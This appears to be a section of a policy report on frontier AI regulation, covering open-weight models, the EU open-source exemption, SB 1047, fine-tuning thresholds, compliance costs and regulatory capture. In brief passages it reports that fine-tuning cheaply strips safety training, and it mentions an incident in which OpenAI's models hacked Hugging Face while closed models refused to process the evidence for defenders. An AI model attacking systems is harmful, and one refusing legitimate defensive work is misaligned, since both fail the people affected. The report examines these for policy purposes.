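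Governments can also compensate medical device makers for slow approval by extending their patents. Patents run from the date of filing, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell a protected device. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model in which up to three more years of protection for the riskiest devices raised development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. AI regulators can't copy this remedy because a government can't make an AI model stay competitive for longer.

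Stern's result about guidance suggests a cheaper improvement. A regulator could publish a list of the documents it requires, the risks it will test for, and its reasons for past decisions with trade secrets removed. B could then prepare its application before the model was finished, without having to hire A's former staff to learn what officials expect. Officials would still have to keep some test questions secret, but not the application requirements or the timetable.

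## Open-weight and open-source projects

Waiting for approval would cost D, the hypothetical non-profit, less than it would cost B, because D has no sales to lose. But the approval decision would matter more in D's case, because officials could not reverse it once D had published its weights.

Money is another reason to treat such projects separately. D earns nothing from its model, so it has to pay for compliance out of grants and donations. Some projects also have no obvious owner. More than 1,000 volunteer researchers built BLOOM, a 2022 language model, on a French public supercomputer, with the company Hugging Face coordinating. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, the coordinator of such a group will usually count as the model's provider, though sometimes the group itself will. A university that volunteered to coordinate could therefore take on the legal duties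 of everyone involved. Setting up a foundation to hold those duties would solve this and cost only some legal fees.

### What D can do before and after release

| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Costly | D can update it |
| Testing | Costly | D can test again, but too late to withhold the model |
| Security for the weights | Costly | Pointless, since the weights are public |
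| Safeguards against misuse | D can train the model to refuse harmful requests | Users can remove them |
| Monitoring use | Nothing to monitor yet | Impossible for copies that other people run |
| Incident reporting | D can set up a contact address | D can report only what it hears about |
| Fixing faults | Costly | D can publish a new version, but nobody has to install it |
| Withdrawal or recall | D can decide not to publish | D can delete its own files, but not other people's copies |

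D could meet the costly duties. If its release counted as commercial, the EU's duties might cost it about $3.2 million. That figure combines C's $300,000 for the general duties, B's costs for a framework and incident reporting, and half of B's costs for testing and outside evaluation, since D has one model and B has two. It excludes security, which D needs only until it publishes. At the computing prices used earlier for C, training D's model would cost roughly $100 million, so compliance would add about 3%. D may still struggle to pay this, because donors often give such projects computing time, which can't be used to pay lawyers.

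Testing an open-weight model properly also takes more work, because the tester has to consider how other people could modify it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers cheaply undid a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can also weaken safeguards by accident. According to CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate. A law that required D to prevent such versions would in effect forbid it to publish weights, while a requirement to test the model with its safeguards removed would only cost D money.

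Incident reporting costs D little but gives a regulator little information. A can monitor requests to its own servers and close a suspicious account, while D might learn of an attack from the news. A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery never begins for incidents D doesn't discover.

A recall order would achieve even less. If the European Commission asked D to recall its model, D could take down its own files, but it has no list of who downloaded them. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) points out that Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, yet the model's weights remained available to download. Legislators can make shutdown and recall duties possible to meet by limiting them to copies that the developer controls, but this leaves the other copies running.

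### Who publishes open weights

Most of the leading open-weight models come from companies far richer than D. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It scored 57 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, about three points behind the best closed model, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is now the leading open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

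How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the ability in question. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). CEPS cites a lead of only 3.3% for closed models on the Arena leaderboard, but that ranking reflects which answers people prefer and is a poor guide to how well a model can hack. The cybersecurity figure is more useful for judging a safety law. If that lag holds, an open-weight model might gain a dangerous hacking skill about half a year after a closed model does.

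Academic and hobby projects are much smaller. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 with about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold, and a hobbyist who adapts a downloaded model uses far less. Size thresholds therefore already exempt nearly all of these projects from American frontier laws. Exempting every open-weight model as well would mainly benefit companies like Amazon and Moonshot. To protect volunteers, legislators should consider who the developer is and what it can afford, as well as whether it publishes its weights.

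### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU exempts open-source models from only some duties. Developers do not have to write technical documentation for regulators, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption survived this summer's Digital Omnibus amendments, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes it as still in force.

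To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, a description of its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission accepts licences that require credit to the original developer or make people share modified versions on the same terms. Licences may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. A licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use, requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, or charges for particular commercial uses.

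Many well-known open-weight models are not open-source by this definition. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because its licence requires a separate agreement from high-revenue companies that sell access to the model. However, the Commission does not require developers to release their training data, which some open-source advocates consider essential.

The developer may still earn money by selling optional support or a premium version, as long as the basic model stays free and usable. It loses the exemption if users can reach the model only through a website that charges them or shows them paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer uses it only for security.

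The exemption is worth little to C. If C published its model under a qualifying licence, it would save the $60,000 estimated earlier for documentation and $20,000 for a representative. It would still pay $220,000 for the other duties, and would have to give away a product that may bring in much of its $30 million in revenue. The exemption helps developers that would have published anyway, but gives others little reason to publish.

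#### Why it ends at systemic risk

The European Commission justifies the exemption partly by arguing that published weights and technical information already make a model transparent. This is a good reason to drop some paperwork, but not the copyright policy or the data summary, because weights reveal little about what a developer trained on. Publishing the weights also does not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Developers of models above the systemic-risk threshold must meet the paperwork duties as well as the heavier ones.

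D, whose model used three times the threshold, would pay $3.2 million. If it qualified for the exemption, it might pay $220,000, the same as C.

D might avoid these obligations in two ways. First, it could argue that a non-profit's free release is not a commercial activity, though this is uncertain because the guidelines give uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. Second, it could ask the Commission to reclassify the model. D would have to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, which should be feasible now that the leading models are about 100 times above the threshold. It could not rely on its safeguards, because the Commission does not accept them as grounds for an exception, and it would have to comply while it waited for an answer.

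A higher threshold would solve D's problem without a special application. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

### California's SB 1047

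The best-known fight over open weights was about SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and that never became law. Its final version covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before releasing it, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives, including copies modified by other people, from causing or enabling a catastrophe. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

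Early drafts defined a full shutdown to include all copies and derivatives. Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers and should not be responsible for what strangers did to their models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that no developer could predict every use of a model. She thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might shut down.

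Wiener had by then narrowed the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, which met the first objection. He also amended the bill so that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would become responsible for the result. Otherwise the original developer remained responsible. In August he softened the general standard, replacing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care".

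The second objection still had some merit. A company that published a large enough model would have had to consider what a stranger could do to it by spending $10 million on fine-tuning. It could have met that duty only by testing carefully before release, and if the tests went badly, it could not have published the weights.

But the bill would have covered very few open models. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest prominent one at the time, used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the threshold, and D's model uses about the same amount. Many academics and hobbyists worried about an indirect effect, because they depended on Meta's models and feared that the company would stop publishing larger ones.

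Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He focused his veto message on a different concern, that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones caused harm. When Wiener returned with SB 53 in 2025, he left out the parts that open-weight developers had found hardest to accept: the shutdown duty, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and the responsibility for other people's modifications.

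### Open weights in current American laws and bills

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but one is hardly necessary because a developer can meet nearly all of the law's duties before release. The law counts making a model available for others to use, modify or copy as deployment, so a covered developer must publish its model report before it uploads the weights. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53* notes that the cybersecurity part of a large developer's framework concerns only unreleased weights. The same is largely true of New York's amended act.

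Some of SB 53's incident categories make little sense for a model whose weights are public. Theft of the weights is not a meaningful category when everyone is authorised to download them, and the law does not define loss of control for cases where thousands of people run their own copies.

The federal bills could be harder on these developers. A summary of the July FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no open-weight exemption. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for violations. An open-weight developer could stop distributing its own files, but it could not comply with an order that also required it to disable existing copies. Those copies would last much longer than the orders, since a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final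 one after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it.

Under the MONITOR Act, officials would have good reason to be slow and strict about approving open releases because they cannot undo them. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability could matter more to open-weight projects than any paperwork. If the final text did not distinguish the original model from a copy modified by someone else, one lawsuit could bankrupt a non-profit. Two provisions are therefore important in judging these bills, one that limits duties to copies "controlled by the developer" and one that specifies who is responsible for modified versions.

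### People who modify someone else's model

Williams and colleagues call anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's model a *downstream developer*. There are probably thousands of them. By early 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. A rule requiring each downstream developer to write a safety framework would affect many more people than any law discussed so far.

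Yet modifications can make a model more dangerous. A downstream developer can remove safeguards or make the model more capable, for instance by teaching it to use a web browser or by writing software that lets it work as an agent. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which most such improvements raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Few cases of harm from modified models have been verified, perhaps because such harm is rare or because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it.

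#### How the EU and the American laws count fine-tuning

In the EU, anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For D's model, that threshold would be 10^25 FLOP. Suppose D's model has 400 billion parameters and a hobbyist fine-tunes it on a billion tokens, which is a lot of text for one person. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9, or 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/4,000 of the threshold. Even C could use as much compute to modify D's model as it used to train its own without becoming the provider of a new model.

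If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the European Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model without systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Someone modifying a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would reach this cutoff with one-ninetieth of the compute needed if the developer had published the figure. Developers that want others to build on their work should therefore disclose their training compute.

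A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the modified one is treated as posing one too, and the modifier must meet all the additional obligations for such models. The Commission accepts that few modifications are large enough to exceed the threshold today and says the rule is mainly for the future.

The test is effective at sparing small developers, but it measures how much training someone did. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little training, so the people most likely to make a model dangerous can stay far below the threshold.

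California counts fine-tuning compute toward its threshold, but its statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass that threshold. A hobbyist who lightly adapts a downloaded frontier model would therefore not qualify. The July FRONTIER Act counts the original run and any later "substantial modification", but Trahan's summary does not say whether a modifier has to count compute that somebody else used. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to define a substantial modification, and the definition could decide whether small companies that adapt large open models have federal duties.

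#### Whom to regulate

Legislators could put duties on downstream developers, make the original developers limit dangerous modifications, or rely on guidance and ordinary liability law. Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance, and they recommend that any rules for original developers include some duties about modification. They would add duties for selected downstream developers only if those developers could still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

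This suits A better than D. A can let customers fine-tune its model through its own servers, inspect what they submit and refuse some of it. D has no such control after release, so any strict duty on original developers in effect applies to its decision to publish. But someone with the weights can examine a modified model more thoroughly than a customer using A's servers can. Duties for a few large modifiers might therefore be more practical for open models than for closed ones.

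### The case for and against an exemption

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It soon had 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. They argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. On 22 July, almost 200 startups had asked the government not to ban Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few American companies. ComplexDiscovery, which describes both letters, points out that many signatories to the industry letter have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run these models.

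The argument about competition is still sound. A startup that can download a model three months behind the best doesn't have to pay to train its own, and it can change supplier if prices rise. Researchers can also examine the weights directly. Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese open-source model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence.

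Defenders of open release also ask how much risk it adds. A 2023 Stanford policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani proposed judging open models by their *marginal risk*, the danger they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. It found limited evidence of added danger, which was a fair reading of the models of 2023, but those were much weaker than today's. The test is also harder to apply to a release that nobody can undo. If D's model turns out to have an unexpected dangerous skill, D can't correct the mistake, while A can switch off a closed model the same day.

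Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which did not sign the industry letter, replied that his company had never advocated a ban on open weights and considered models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open ones became harder to release, but open-weight developers could comply with this proposal. They would test before publication, when they can still decide whether to release a model, and the proposal need not require them to control copies afterwards.

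A developer could also offer the model through its own servers first and publish the weights a few months later if nothing went wrong. This would reveal some dangers that tests miss. If D needed 500 rented chips at $2 an hour each, three months of hosting would cost it about $2.2 million, so a law that required hosting first should probably come with public computing for non-profits.

CEPS suggests putting duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Platforms could check that a large model had passed its tests before hosting it and take down versions known to be dangerous. They have staff and revenue, which many volunteer projects lack, but they might refuse small projects they had no time to check. People could still share the files through mirrors and torrents, so taking down a dangerous model would make it harder to find but would not eliminate it.

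## Whether compliance costs reduce competition

Under both California's law and the EU's, compliance takes a larger share of revenue from B, the hypothetical entrant, than from A, the incumbent. This puts B at a disadvantage, but it harms customers only if they end up with fewer good models to choose from or pay more for them. For that to happen, the cost must burden some firms more than others. It must also be large enough to make a firm stay out of the market, leave it or attempt less. Finally, customers must have no close substitute for what that firm would have sold.

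### Raising rivals' costs

Economists once worried mainly about predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm sells at a loss until its rivals fail and then raises its prices. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a cheaper strategy, in which the firm increases its rivals' costs. The firm does not have to lose money first, and it can profit even if the rivals survive, because they will produce less. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard that shuts out rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

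Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. Each small firm keeps producing until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the market price. If a rule raises that marginal cost, the small firms cut output and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Suppose a rule adds $2 to the small firms' marginal cost and 30 cents to the dominant firm's average cost, and the price rises by $1. The dominant firm then makes an extra 70 cents per unit without selling any more. The price rises less if customers can easily do without the product.

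Regulation can harm customers without harming small firms. In an industry that newcomers cannot enter, a rule that costs every firm the same can increase all their profits if customers have little choice but to pay higher prices. Checking only whether costs are unequal would not reveal this harm.

The theory fits frontier AI law only loosely. Writing a safety framework costs B money but does not change what B spends to answer one more customer's question. A fixed cost like this affects prices only if it drives firms out or keeps them from entering. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Coate and Kleit examined two well-known cases and found that the facts did not fit the theory. They accepted its logic but called its practical uses "extremely limited".

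### What happened after the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing on 25 May 2018, restricts how firms collect, share and use personal data. It has no general exemption for small firms. The maximum fine is 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, so a small firm can face a fine larger than its annual revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using software that made them look like a French user, and recorded which vendors each site used. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, sites were using 15% fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors,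 so market concentration (how far a few firms dominate) rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining most.

Three quarters of the fall in vendor use came within two days of the deadline, so the law is by far the most likely cause. The later figures are harder to interpret. By the end of 2018, both vendor use and concentration had returned to their old levels overall, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Vendor use had been growing for years, and the study had no good comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have decided they could safely relax their compliance. The study measured market shares and has no data on prices.

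Higher compliance costs may not be why the small vendors lost business. Their customers were choosing whom to trust with a legal risk and may have thought large vendors were safer. B could lose sales in the same way, even under a law that cost it very little, if corporate buyers began to worry about their AI suppliers' legal position.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much, so some of the missing apps would have been popular. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from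 apps.

The law applied to any app with users in the EU, so this study also lacked a good comparison group. Compliance costs may not explain the whole fall, because the GDPR also limited targeted advertising and therefore cut revenue. In a survey of 650 German developers that accompanied the study, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey left out developers who had gone out of business.

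Many apps earn so little that a few days of legal work would make them unprofitable. This is a good reason to worry about any AI law that covers hobbyists and very small companies, but weak evidence about B, which has already spent $1.5 billion.

### Which firms spend the most on compliance

For American businesses as a whole, the smallest firms do not bear the heaviest compliance burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance from 2002 to 2014. It scores 19,636 work tasks by how closely they relate to regulation and combines the scores with government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces. The average share was 1.34% on the paper's narrowest definition and 3.33% on a broad one that included tax.

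The share of wages spent on compliance was highest for firms with around 500 employees, 47% above the share for the smallest firms and 18% above that for the largest. This implies that the share was about a quarter higher for the largest firms than for the smallest. The researchers attributed the rise among smaller firms to exemptions and the fall among larger ones to economies of scale, since a large company can assign the work to specialists. They found no sign that lenient inspection of small firms explained the pattern.

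The data combine rules that have size thresholds with rules that don't. They exclude fees to outside lawyers and auditors, the initial cost of learning the rules, and forgone profits. They also cover only existing firms, so they miss people who decided not to start a firm because of the rules.

An exemption can therefore move the disadvantage from the smallest firms to those that have just grown too large to qualify. B is in a similar position in the EU, but not under the American state laws.

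### When small companies are exempt

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, spares some smaller companies part of the cost of compliance. It requires managers of every public company to assess the controls that keep the accounts accurate. An outside auditor must also check that assessment, unless the company has less than $75 million of publicly held shares. Since 2020 the exemption has also covered companies with up to $700 million of such shares if their revenue is below $100 million. Regulators had in mind biotechnology firms that, like B, spend years developing a product before they sell anything.

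The US Government Accountability Office's report *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year companies lost the exemption, and by much less the following year. The sample had only 98 companies and does not represent all public firms. One exempt biotechnology company expected that losing the exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

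Some companies seem to have stayed small to avoid this. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* examined how many firms were just below the $75 million threshold. It found no bunching before the act and a modest amount afterwards, nearly all between 2003 and 2009. Columbia Business School describes a study by Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu that used bunching below three regulatory thresholds to estimate compliance costs at 4.3% of the market value of a typical public company. The first study is more cautious about such estimates because nobody can observe what it costs a firm to keep its share value below a threshold.

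Even with their high estimate, Ewens and his co-authors attributed only about 7.3% of the decline in American stock market listings to regulatory costs. They thought the growth of private funding was a more likely cause, because companies no longer needed the public markets. A cost that is large enough to change how firms behave near a threshold can still explain little about how many firms there are.

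The exemption also has a drawback, since exempt companies issued 62% of all corrections to published accounts in 2023 but make up about half of the companies that file. The Securities and Exchange Commission nevertheless proposed in May to raise the threshold from $700 million to $2 billion, which would significantly expand the number of exempt companies, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

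### Which barrier stops an entrant

Building a frontier model costs far more than compliance. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, about $109 million a day, it would spend B's annual budget of $500 million in less than five days. Some of the money presumably pays for serving customers, and an entrant with few customers would not need to match that part. But Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold.

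Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive final training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research and generating training data.

The next table divides B's budget using older cost shares. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that hardware made up 47 to 67% of the cost of developing a frontier model, research staff 29 to 49%, and energy 2 to 6%. The compliance figures are the estimates from earlier sections.

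| Item | Cost to B | Share of B's annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other hardware | $235–335 million a year | 47–67% |
| Research staff | $145–245 million a year | 29–49% |
| Energy | $10–30 million a year | 2–6% |
| American state transparency laws | $0.23 million a year | 0.05% |
| EU duties | $8 million in the first year | 1.6% |
| Three-month wait for approval | $45 million each time | 9% |

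Chips, and the capital to buy them, are a far more serious obstacle than compliance. B's duties in Europe would cost less than its electricity. If B had to triple its spending every year to keep up, its budget would have to grow by another $8 million roughly every three days.

Suppose an investor expects B to be worth $15 billion if it succeeds. At a cost of $1.5 billion over three years, backing B breaks even if it has a 10% chance of success. Adding $8 million a year for the EU's duties raises the necessary chance to 10.16%, and one three-month wait for approval raises it to about 10.5%. Nobody can estimate a startup's chance of success that precisely, so these costs should rarely decide whether B enters. They could still cause a company that was about to run out of money to fail, and a long or open-ended wait is the most likely to do this.

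The argument is weaker for a company that enters cheaply, and this is the best case for critics of a threshold based only on compute. Epoch AI points out that if most frontier spending goes to exploration, a competitor that learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the price. If such a competitor could build a model above the EU's compute threshold for $50 million, and its duties cost as much as B's, they would add 16% to its budget. If success were worth $500 million, the chance of success it needed to break even would rise from 10% to 11.6%.

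If B stayed out, customers could still choose among several established developers and open-weight models about three months behind the best. For most uses those are close substitutes, so the loss of one entrant should not raise prices much. The loss would matter more to customers who need the most capable model, because they have far fewer suppliers. It would also matter more if the rule stopped developers like D, the hypothetical non-profit, from publishing weights, because customers would lose those substitutes too.

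None of the studies above measures entry into frontier AI, and the laws are too new for a similar study of their effects. So few companies reach the frontier that a drop in entry would also be hard to distinguish from chance. If an average of two companies a year reached it, about 40% of years would have one or none by chance alone. The evidence therefore does not show whether these laws have reduced entry.

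### How rules can help an entrant

B has no track record, and a rule can help it earn trust. GAO reports that an auditor's check generally increases investors' confidence in a company's accounts. Several studies it reviewed found that a group of young companies exempt from the check sold their shares at a larger discount when they first listed. An exemption from safety audits could similarly make buyers wary of B. If so, B might do better to pay perhaps $600,000 a year for a voluntary audit than to save the money and lose a large customer.

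A common standard would make that audit more useful. After the GDPR, websites had no easy way to tell whether a small vendor was safe to use, which may be why they kept the large ones. If hospitals and banks all accepted the same certificate, B could show it to each of them instead of answering separate questionnaires. But if auditors are scarce and serve A first, B may not be able to get the certificate, and the standard would become another advantage for A.

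Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further and argues that clear rules attract investment because uncertainty about liability paralyses companies. This is plausible for a firm like B, whose investors dislike unknown legal risks. But as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which are quite different from rules for frontier AI.

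Requiring safety research may also help competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes this research as a fixed, upfront cost with large spillovers, meaning that other companies benefit from the results without paying for them. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, uses this to explain why developers do too little of it. If a law made one developer do more and publish the results, a competitor could adopt the methods for much less than the first developer had paid to develop them.

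Duties that apply only to large firms can also favour small ones, as France's exemption for small employers did. If the duty were a fixed cost, it would have little effect on A. An extra $7.8 million a year for an auditor and a licensed verifier would not make A charge more or sell less. A delay that applied only to A's releases would help B more than a fixed cost would. The first maker of a new medical device faces a similar delay, because it waits longer for approval than the second.

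### Rules for specialists only

Legislators also have to decide whether to put safety duties on companies that build general models, companies that adapt them, or both. Suppose C, the small company, gave up training its own models and adapted A's for use in hospitals. Politicians who want to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself would put the duties on C.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model in which this choice can make products less safe. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the general-purpose developer invests in the product's safety, and the specialist can improve it further before selling the product. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's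 cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each additional improvement costs more than the last.

The table shows the results if the companies split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety required | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
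| 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety. If the law requires 0.49 from the specialist alone, the developer can stop spending on safety, because it knows the specialist must meet the requirement. The specialist does only what the law demands, so total safety falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. The developer's profit rises by 31%, while the specialist earns barely enough to stay in business.

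Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The effect cannot occur if the minimum is at least as high as the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. A well-chosen rule that applies to both companies can leave both better off, as in the last row, because each gains from the other's safety work and the law prevents either from cutting its own, as it would otherwise be tempted to do.

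Among other simplifications, the model treats safety as a single number that everyone can measure and assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. It also has only one general-purpose developer, so it can't show how a rule affects competition between A and B. It is more useful for judging how a rule affects C. A weak rule on specialists alone would shift the work and profit between them and A in A's favour, and small specialists might then stop entering the market. The frontier laws in this report avoid this problem because they put their main duties on the general-purpose developer, but a law that exempted A and regulated only the businesses that adapt its models would risk causing it.

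## Judging claims of regulatory capture

A law that put safety duties only on businesses that adapt general-purpose models would benefit A, the hypothetical incumbent. Proving regulatory capture would also require evidence that A had obtained the law and that the law was bad for the public.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture". He argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it mainly serves them. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, so an industry with political power will often prefer a rule that keeps newcomers out. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let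 any new major airline start since the board was created in 1938.

Politics doesn't always favour the largest firms. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received only 3.8%. Stigler thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. The revenue thresholds in American AI laws may partly reflect the same influence, since startups and their investors were among the loudest critics of earlier bills.

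Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost every policy helps somebody, so a search for winners will almost always find some. A rule can serve the public and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug law, which makes companies prove that new drugs are safe and effective. Established companies can afford this far more easily than small ones, but patients still benefit from the testing.

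Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, an accuser has to:

- say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that someone could show the answer to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

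A motive for capture is not enough to show that capture occurred. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railroads could make use of the commission. The letter shows only that one observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have often cited it as proof that they did. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are the more common problem.

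They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In *weak capture*, industry influence reduces the benefits of a rule, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. So even a well-proven charge of capture may be a reason to amend a law rather than repeal it.

### Strict rules or weak rules

People use the word "capture" for two opposite accusations. Carpenter and Moss call them entry-barrier capture and corrosive capture.

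| | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm wants | Strict rules that exclude rivals | Weak rules that leave it alone |
| Typical requests | Licences, expensive fixed duties, no exemptions | Voluntary standards, narrow definitions, limits on regulators' powers |
| Who loses | Entrants and their customers | People harmed by unsafe products |
| Evidence to look for | Rivals' costs rise much more than the firm's | Duties shrink during drafting, or nobody enforces them |
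| Likely remedy | Exemptions, simpler duties or repeal | Stronger duties or a stronger regulator |

A reader who confuses them may choose a remedy that makes the problem worse. For example, repealing a law because a company had weakened it would give that company even more of what it wanted.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interview sessions, held in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three raised the possibility that companies would use regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. One said that AI companies were not trying to build moats because they had yet to commercialise their products, which is no longer a good argument. The other made the argument, still a good one,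 that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

The experts mentioned agenda-setting more than any other channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company sets the agenda when it influences which risks officials consider important or offers its own safety policy as the model for a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and industry funding of academic research in 10. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American policy. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews are better evidence of how influence works than of how common capture is.

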